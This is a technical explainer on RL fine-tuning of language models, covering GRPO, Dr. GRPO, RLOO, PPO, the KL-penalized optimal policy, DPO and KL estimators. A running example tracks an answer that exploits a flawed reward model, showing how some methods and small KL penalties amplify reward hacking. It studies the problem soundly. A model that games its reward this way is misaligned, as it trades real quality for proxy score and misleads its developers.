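The table compares the three advantages on a group with one correct answer and on a group from the three-answer example.

| Group | Answer | Reward | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct, seven wrong | Correct | 1 | +2.65 | +0.88 | +1 |
| | Each wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Five honest, two weak, one exploiting | Each honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
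| | Each weak | 0 | −1.15 | −1 | −1.14 |
| | Exploiting | 3 | +2.31 | +2 | +2.29 |

In the first group, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or 0.33. Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives advantages of +2.47 and −0.35.

In the second group, the mean reward is 1, the same as the reward for an honest answer, so the honest answers get an advantage of 0 and only the exploit gets a positive advantage. If the eighth answer had been weak instead of an exploit, each honest answer would have received an advantage of +0.77 under GRPO. About 8% of groups of eight from the reference model contain at least one exploit.

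Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of an extreme reward, since no answer in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1), or 2.65 for eight answers. If the reward model gave the exploit a reward of 30 instead of 3, its advantage would rise to 29.3 under RLOO but only to 2.64 under GRPO. The honest answers would then get −0.35 and the weak ones −0.45, so GRPO would barely distinguish between them.

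### Whether PPO's extra machinery helps

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF does not need most of PPO's components. Traditional reinforcement learning often starts from random weights, where noisy gradients can ruin a policy. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected the noise to be a minor problem.

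They tested this by changing PPO one part at a time. The reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, which suggests that relying on the critic added bias that hurt training more than the reduction in noise helped. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved training. They then compared complete methods, using GPT-4 to judge the trained models' answers against reference answers.

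| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RAFT, best of 4 answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

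RLOO beat RAFT in every comparison where both used the same number of answers per prompt, probably because RAFT discards all but the best answer. The gap between RLOO and PPO is harder to interpret because PPO's dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt. Yuan and colleagues later traced a similar shortening to a badly initialized critic, so the PPO runs may have been unusually poor. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimization, so their results don't show which method exploits a reward model sooner.

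Later evidence supports part of the argument. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that the same 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.567 with PPO and 0.575 with GRPO after 250 training steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. But Yuan and colleagues' repaired PPO beat GRPO on competition mathematics, and it did better with the policy's λ below 1. Answer length may explain the disagreement. Ahmadian and colleagues used a context of 512 tokens, and longer reasoning leaves more noise for a good critic to remove. Some developers have since returned to critics. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes one such method, VAPO, which adjusts advantage estimation to the length of the answer.

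### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

When a checker gives rewards of 1 or 0, the effect of the division has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if k of G answers are correct, GRPO's update for the prompt, before clipping and length averaging, is

σ · (average of ∇log π over correct answers − average over wrong answers), where σ = √(k(G − k))/G

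Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. For a prompt with one correct answer in eight, σ is 0.33 and σ² is 0.11. For an evenly split prompt, they are 0.5 and 0.25. If the term in brackets is equally large for both prompts, the harder prompt's update is 66% as large as the evenly split prompt's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more relative weight than Dr. GRPO does, but an even split still produces the largest update.

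For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards turns the policy gradient ∇q, where q is the probability of solving the prompt, into ∇q/√(q(1 − q)). This is the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√q), so GRPO maximizes that function, while REINFORCE maximizes q and filtering maximizes log q. The table gives the weight on ∇q under each method.

| Method | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 50% of the time | Solved 99% of the time |
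|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO, Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Filtering, averaged per prompt | 100 | 2 | 1 |

On Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards increases the extremely easy or extremely hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Liu and colleagues consider this a bias and remove it. Lambert points out that problems with a single correct answer in the group then count for less, although the model may have the most to learn from them. The choice seems to matter little for average accuracy. *BNPO* (Xiao, Zhang and Cao, 2025) compares GRPO with REINFORCE using a group-average baseline on four mathematics benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 38.4% and REINFORCE scored 38.9%. Both scored 47.1% with a 7-billion-parameter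 model. The choice could matter more for reward hacking. If the model cannot solve a problem but one of its eight answers passes, that answer is an exploit, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) With 0/1 rewards, the probability of such a group is

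q^G + (1 − q)^G

With eight answers per prompt, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is 0.8% when the model solves the problem half the time and 66% when it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the average over Big-Math at 44%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that groups with identical rewards shrink the batch's gradient and make it more sensitive to noise.

*DAPO* (2025) avoids groups in which every answer gets the same reward by using *dynamic sampling*, which draws extra prompts and keeps only groups with some answers marked correct and others marked wrong. This makes better use of each update, but it can also concentrate training on exploits. If the model can't solve a problem honestly, DAPO keeps only groups in which some answers exploit the grader and others fail. Once the policy cheats every time, all the answers get the same reward again, and neither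 GRPO nor DAPO produces an update that would undo the behaviour.

When all answers tie on the main reward, a small second reward can have a large and harmful effect. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four of them get a bonus of 0.01 for being short. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the short answers had been correct. Under RLOO, the advantages would be only about ±0.006. *EFRame* (2025) warns that such groups can lead to reward hacking and uses 0/1 rewards wherever possible.

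### Averaging over tokens

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length T_i, which gives the factor 1/T_i in the objective. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length. The table compares these rules for a correct answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer of 400 tokens with an advantage of −1. It uses a constant of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO.

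| Rule | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, wrong | Total weight, correct | Total weight, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.005 | −0.00125 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| DAPO | +0.002 | −0.002 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.0005 | −0.0005 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

The policy gradient does not divide by length, so Dr. GRPO matches it up to a constant. DAPO also weights all tokens in a group equally, but its divisor changes from group to group. If the wrong answer had 900 tokens, DAPO would halve the weight of every token in both answers, while Dr. GRPO's weights would stay the same.

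Under GRPO, a wrong answer of 100 tokens would receive four times the penalty per token of a 400-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. The net effect on length depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on correct answers favours shorter outputs and training only on wrong ones favours longer outputs. In the experiments of *RL in Name Only?* (2025), wrong answers contributed significantly to the growth in length.

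Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards as well as the division by length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

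So longer answers during training are weak evidence that the model is learning to reason more thoroughly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends trying Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which answer training favours. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a binary outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

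Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen event rate. A minimal model chose one of 99 tokens, standing for probabilities from 1% to 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The outcomes came from real experiments. The model gave four answers per prompt, and the researchers tested it on genes left out of training. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the events happened.

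| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO drove predictions to 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and to 99% for every category above it. No longer dividing by the standard deviation fixed this. Accuracy hardly differed between methods because it depends only on whether a prediction is on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The gene experiment used no length averaging, and changing the clipping limits on the artificial data made almost no difference, which leaves division by the standard deviation as the cause.

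For example, suppose an event occurs 70% of the time, and half of the answers in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. All the answers are scored against the same outcome.

| Outcome | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, mean only | Advantage of 90%, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
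| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.4 |

The 90% prediction usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot. When training subtracts only the mean, its average advantage is negative, as it should be. GRPO rescales both outcomes to the same size, so a large loss counts no more than a small win, and the overconfident prediction gets a positive advantage on average. A prediction of 99% would beat 90% in the same way.

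With a fixed answer key and a large group, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is nearly constant for a given prompt, so dividing by it changes the prompt's weight but not which answers training favours. When chance decides the outcome, the standard deviation for the same prompt varies with the outcome, and GRPO can favour an answer that earns a lower average reward.

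## Reward maximization with a KL penalty and its optimal policy

PPO, GRPO and their relatives are ways of climbing toward a goal. In RLHF that goal is usually the average reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt x, it is

J(π) = average over π of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

The policy that maximizes J has an exact formula. It shows which behaviour a given reward and β favour, regardless of the training algorithm.

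### Deriving the optimum

Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into J makes π_ref cancel:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ β · log( π*(y|x)/π(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x) ] = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z(x)

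The last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. The identity holds in the three-answer example. At β = 1, log Z is 0.873 and the reference model's divergence from π* is 0.143. The difference is 0.73, which equals the reference model's average reward because its KL penalty is zero.

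*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states that this result requires the reference model to assign every answer a probability above zero and the rewards to have an upper limit. If no setting of the model's weights produces π* exactly, the best available policy is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the proof to whole agent runs. When tool replies are random, however, π* also raises the probability of replies that lead to higher reward. The agent can't control those replies, so in general it can only approximate π*.

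### Why nobody can sample from π* directly

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers. It cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared:

π*(y_1|x)/π*(y_2|x) = [ π_ref(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_2|x) ] · exp( (r_1 − r_2)/β )

Computing Z itself would require a score for every possible answer. Writing an answer token by token is no easier, because the right probability for the next token depends on everything that could follow it. If Z(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations of the text s, then

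π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · Z(s·a)/Z(s)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to open with token A or token B. After A, every continuation scores 1. After B, half score 0 and half score 2. Both openings have an average reward of 1, but at β = 1 the averages of exp(r/β) are 2.72 for A and 4.19 for B, so π* opens with B 61% of the time. It gives more probability to openings that sometimes lead to very high scores. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the special case where the reward is the model's own log-probability, and proves that adjusting each token's probability separately cannot reproduce the whole-answer target without information about the continuations.

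Sampling many complete answers avoids the problem but takes more compute. Rejection sampling accepts an answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), which requires knowing the highest possible reward, r_max. In the three-answer example, it would accept 12% of answers at β = 1 and 1% at β = 0.25. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its divergence from π* shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary best-of-n does not match π* in general.

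Estimating Z from samples becomes unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.25, the exploiting answer contributes 98% of Z but appears in 1% of samples. A batch of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it, and the estimate of Z would then be about 39 instead of 1,666.

### The three-answer example at different values of β

The table gives the optimal policy for several values of β. The probability of the honest answer is also the policy's true quality. The KL divergence is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

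| β | Honest | Weak | Exploiting | Average proxy reward | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.195 | 0.030 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.121 | 0.084 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.031 | 0.425 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.0002 | 0.977 | 2.95 | 4.40 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks at 0.797 near β = 1.1 and then collapses, dropping below its starting value of 0.70 at about β = 0.63.

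The ratio formula explains the turn. The honest answer starts out 70 times as likely as the exploiting one, which is equivalent to a reward advantage of β · log 70, or 4.25β. The exploiting answer scores 2 higher, so it becomes the more likely of the two when 4.25β is less than 2, or β is below 0.47. The formula depends on the rewards only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β that is safe with one reward model may not be safe with another.

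If rewards are 1 or 0 and the reference model solves a prompt with probability q, the optimal policy's odds of solving it are exp(1/β) · q/(1 − q). At β = 0.1, a success rate of 1% becomes 99.6%. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate and calculate β from it. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to accepted answers, which is also the distribution that filtering with a checker targets.

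### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates prior probabilities in light of evidence. The reference model supplies the prior, and exp(r/β) supplies the evidence for each answer. The prior favours the honest answer over the exploiting one by 70 to 1. At β = 1, the evidence favours the exploiting answer by 7.4 to 1, so the honest answer is still 9.5 times as likely under π*. At β = 0.25, the same rewards give evidence of 2,981 to 1, which makes the exploiting answer 43 times as likely as the honest one. Training amounts to *variational inference*, the search for the distribution in some family that is closest to the updated one.

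On this reading, training can fail either because the target is wrong or because it doesn't reach the target. At β = 0.25 in the example, the target is wrong, so a better training algorithm would only make the exploit more common.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only top-scoring answers. They consider this a defect even when the reward is perfect, partly because a model with a full distribution over answers can express uncertainty. They also cite methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning and get comparable results, and conclude that distribution matching accounts for the success of RLHF.

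Some researchers accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They argue that a model meant to make a decision should give the best answer every time. If variety matters, they say, the reward can measure it, and closeness to a model of web text is a poor substitute. They still value the KL penalty in practice, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its drift away from answers that the reward model can judge. Defenders of the Bayesian reading answer that accurate feedback may never exist for some tasks, so staying close to existing text is itself a protection.

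The disagreement depends largely on how accurate the reward is. If the reward in the example were true quality, the optimal policy would give the honest answer 86% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.25, and a weaker penalty would always be better. With the flawed reward, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 makes the policy much worse.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) builds on the Bayesian reading but notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping a run at a chosen KL divergence. A run that stops early has not reached π*, so the formula describes it only loosely. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also don't explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in earlier RLHF experiments.

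### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for π* to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Their method, DPO, starts from the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) cancels, and with it the sum that nobody can compute. Putting the trained policy π in place of π* turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy:

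Loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β · log( π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x) ) )

As before, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are 2.127 for the exploiting answer and 0.127 for the honest one. The log-ratios differ by 2, as the rewards do, so they give the same predicted probability of 88% that people would prefer the exploiting answer.

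Write r̂ for β · log(π/π_ref), the policy's *implicit reward*. A training step then changes the weights in the direction

β · σ( r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c) ) · [ ∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x) ]

The bracket makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, or 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely.

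The derivation makes several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution, and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) spells out.
- There are enough comparisons to determine the reward differences. For answers that never appear in the data, the result depends on how the network generalizes.

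The standard procedure also samples the answers to be compared from the reference model. When developers reuse someone else's comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue. But it doesn't protect against flawed preferences. If the people comparing answers overrate a confident style as much as the reward model in the example does, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, including the exploit.

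### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty in J is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the policy's answers. The *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's answers. They object to different changes:

| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the honest answer | 0.36 | Infinite |
| Gives the exploiting answer half the time, with the others reduced in proportion | 1.61 | 0.64 |

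Reverse KL is more useful than forward KL for keeping a rare exploit rare, because it is high when the policy often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. Forward KL is high when the policy drops answers that the reference model often gives.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets the two penalized objectives side by side and derives an optimal policy for each. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

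π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this policy gives the exploiting answer 56% of the time, compared with 8% under the reverse penalty. The same β doesn't mean the same strength in both cases, so a fairer comparison matches the average proxy reward, which is 2.02 here. A reverse penalty reaches that reward at β = 0.46 and leaves the honest answer with 46%, while the forward penalty leaves it with 35%.

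Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a KL divergence, but in the forward direction, from the training data to the policy. Lambert uses this difference in direction to explain why reinforcement learning tends to preserve more of a model's earlier abilities. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a version of this for a model with one old and one new behaviour. Minimizing forward KL on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, whereas minimizing reverse KL to a target containing both behaviours keeps the old one. However, these two cases differ in target as well as direction, and when the fine-tuning data included a fraction of old samples, forward KL preserved the old behaviour at exactly that fraction.

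### Whether the objective causes the loss of diversity

Models trained with checkable rewards often give less varied answers. Their first answers improve, but further samples add less, and with many samples per problem they sometimes solve fewer problems than the model they started from. Several papers attribute this to the objective, and we can test their claims using the formula for π*.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because π* gives every answer a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be very small. At β = 0.25 in the example, the weak answer has a probability of 0.02% and the exploit has nearly all of the probability.

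*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) takes the opposite view and traces mode collapse to two properties of the objective. First, the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 more than another answer multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000. Second, when rewards are equal, π* keeps the reference model's ratios, so a correct solution that starts out 99 times as likely as another stays 99 times as likely at every β.

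The exponential effect can cause collapse when scores vary continuously, as a reward model's do. When two responses get equal rewards, π* preserves the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, so a lopsided ratio doesn't get worse. With 0/1 rewards, π* raises the success rate on every prompt that the reference model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which also raises the chance of at least one success in k samples, for every k. The exact optimum therefore can't explain why a trained model solves fewer of its training problems than it did before training.

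*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) includes a toy test that rewards two separate groups of actions equally. GRPO covered both groups whenever β was above zero. The paper attributes the loss of diversity in ordinary reinforcement learning to the optimization process rather than the optimum.

The gradient formula from the three-answer example supports this. An answer's logit rises by p(r − J), so of two equally good answers, the more common one gains more at each step and its lead widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this effect to maximizing the average reward and treats the KL penalty only as a way to offset it. Many RLVR recipes omit the penalty, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes. Every mixture of correct answers then earns the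 same maximum reward, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy from repeating a single one.

Another possible cause is a model that cannot represent π*. In an example from Dymetman, three of five possible answers are correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's mix of correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.06, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective. At such a small β, π* keeps the reference model's mix of correct answers and makes almost no errors. A model that can't represent π* has to trade variety against errors, and a small β puts nearly all the weight on avoiding errors.

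Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) partly blame reverse KL and propose other divergences. Switching to a forward KL penalty does not reliably fix the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum under a forward penalty also concentrates on one strategy when β is small enough relative to the reward gap. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random.

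*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* changes the rewards instead. Its method, MARA, picks a good answer that the reference model often gives and raises the reward of rarer good answers until π* makes them equally likely. By the ratio formula, the required bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the common answer is under the reference model. MARA improved both the diversity and the quality of outputs from language models and from models that design molecules. But it relies on the scorer to identify good answers, so if a rare answer gets a high score by cheating, the bonus makes it as likely as an honest solution.

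### How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the same formula to calculate the largest possible gain in reward. Averaging the equation for r over π* and then over π_ref gives

average reward under π* = β · KL(π*‖π_ref) + β · log Z

average reward under π_ref = −β · KL(π_ref‖π*) + β · log Z

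The optimal policy's expected reward exceeds the reference policy's by β times the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions. This sum is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the expected reward rises from 0.730 to 1.047. The gain of 0.317 is the sum of the two divergences, 0.174 and 0.143.

The paper presents this as a correction to the square-root rule that Korbak and colleagues could not explain. The two agree close to the reference model, where β is large and the gain is approximately √(2 · Var(r) · KL), with Var(r) the variance of the reward under the reference model. This approximation gives 0.30 at β = 1, where the exact gain is 0.317, but only 1.50 at β = 0.25, where the exact gain is 2.22.

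A second theorem predicts the effect of training on any other measure r′, such as true quality, from the reference model's answers alone:

gain in r′ = covariance under π_ref of r′ and exp(r/β)/Z

In the example, true quality rises by 0.095 at β = 1 but falls by 0.677 at β = 0.25. An error in the proxy reward multiplies an answer's weight by exp(error/β), so its effect grows quickly as the penalty weakens. The exploiting answer has an error of 3, which multiplies its weight by about 20 at β = 1 and about 163,000 at β = 0.25.

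Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the resulting loss in proportion to 1/√n, provided the models' errors cancel on average. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the models share, such as scoring confident prose too highly.

To see how close real methods come to the limit, they tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarizing Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on responding safely to harmful prompts. They used 10,000 reference answers per prompt to estimate the highest possible reward at each KL. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to the limit at every KL. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even though they searched extensively for good settings and reported the best runs.

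The gap doesn't necessarily mean PPO and GRPO are poor algorithms. The limit treats each prompt separately, while a trained network has to handle all prompts with one set of weights. Best-of-n also has to generate n answers every time someone uses it.

More proxy reward at the same KL divergence is not always an improvement either. In the earlier calculation without a penalty, the policy at one point had a true quality of 0.98, an average proxy reward of 1.00 and a KL divergence of about 0.29 nats. The optimal policy at that divergence, with β near 0.83, has a higher average proxy reward of 1.15 but a true quality of only 0.78, because it gives the exploiting answer 12% of the time.

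## How the KL penalty is estimated and applied in training code

A training program cannot compute the KL divergence in the objective exactly, because the definition sums over every possible answer. The divergence does split into one term per token:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over answers from π of Σ_t KL_t, where KL_t = Σ_a π(a|s_t) · log( π(a|s_t)/π_ref(a|s_t) )

Each KL_t covers only the next token, so a program could compute it by summing over the whole vocabulary. It would still have to sample the text before each token, and storing the probabilities would take a lot of memory. For 512 answers of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one model's probabilities alone would fill about a terabyte. Most code therefore uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy generated.

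### The estimators k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from such samples. With u = π_ref(a|s)/π(a|s) for the sampled token, they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4 = 0.193 nats.

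| Estimator | If the policy samples A (u = 0.625) | If it samples B (u = 2.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

k1 is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative although the divergence never is. k2 is less noisy but biased. k3 adds u − 1 to k1, which works like a baseline. The average of u over the policy's samples is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = 1, so the addition changes the noise but not the average. k3 is also never negative, because log u is never greater than u − 1.

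Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. k2's bias was only 0.2% there, but it grew to 25% at a divergence of 0.5. k3 looks like the best of the three for measuring KL, but training also needs the gradient, and an estimator that measures KL well doesn't necessarily give a good gradient.

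### In the reward or in the loss

PPO-based RLHF puts the penalty in the reward. Each token earns −β · k1, and the last token also earns the reward model's score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. GRPO instead adds β · k3 to the loss. In code, the two placements look roughly like this:

```
log_u = ref_logp - logp

# penalty in the reward
token_reward = beta * log_u.detach()
token_reward[last_token] += score

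# penalty in the loss
k3 = log_u.exp() - 1 - log_u
loss = policy_loss + beta * k3.mean()
```

The first version treats the penalty as a constant, like any other reward, while in the second the software differentiates through it.

The placement of the penalty also affects answer length. A penalty in the reward adds up over the answer. With β = 0.05 and an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer loses 0.5 and a 10,000-token answer loses 5, while a correct answer may earn only 1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a possible reason why PPO's placement keeps answers from getting longer. The divergence between whole answers grows with length, so the effect is not an estimation error. GRPO's loss averages over tokens, which removes most of the effect.

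### What each combination does to the gradient

The average of any estimator k depends on the weights in two ways. The weights affect the value of k on a given sample, and they affect which samples the policy produces. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of [ k · ∇log π ]

A penalty in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, because the software cannot differentiate through sampling, while a penalty in the reward gives only the second part.

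For k1, the first part is zero on average. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples by the same identity that keeps baselines from biasing the policy gradient. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but doesn't, on average, pull the policy toward the reference model, whatever the value of β. The second part is the whole expected gradient, so putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.

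For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − u) · ∇log π. The 1 drops out by the same identity, leaving

average of ∇k3 = −Σ_a π · (π_ref/π) · ∇log π = −Σ_a π_ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, although the value of k3 estimates the reverse KL. The next table gives the average gradient on A's logit in the two-token example. Training subtracts the penalty, so a positive number means the penalty pushes A's probability back down toward 50%.

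| Penalty | Average gradient on A's logit |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | +0.222 |
| k1 in the reward | +0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | +0.222 |
| k3 in the loss | +0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 |

k3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference model. Token B has become too rare, and its k3 is large for that reason. As part of the reward, that large penalty punishes the policy for writing B and makes it rarer still.

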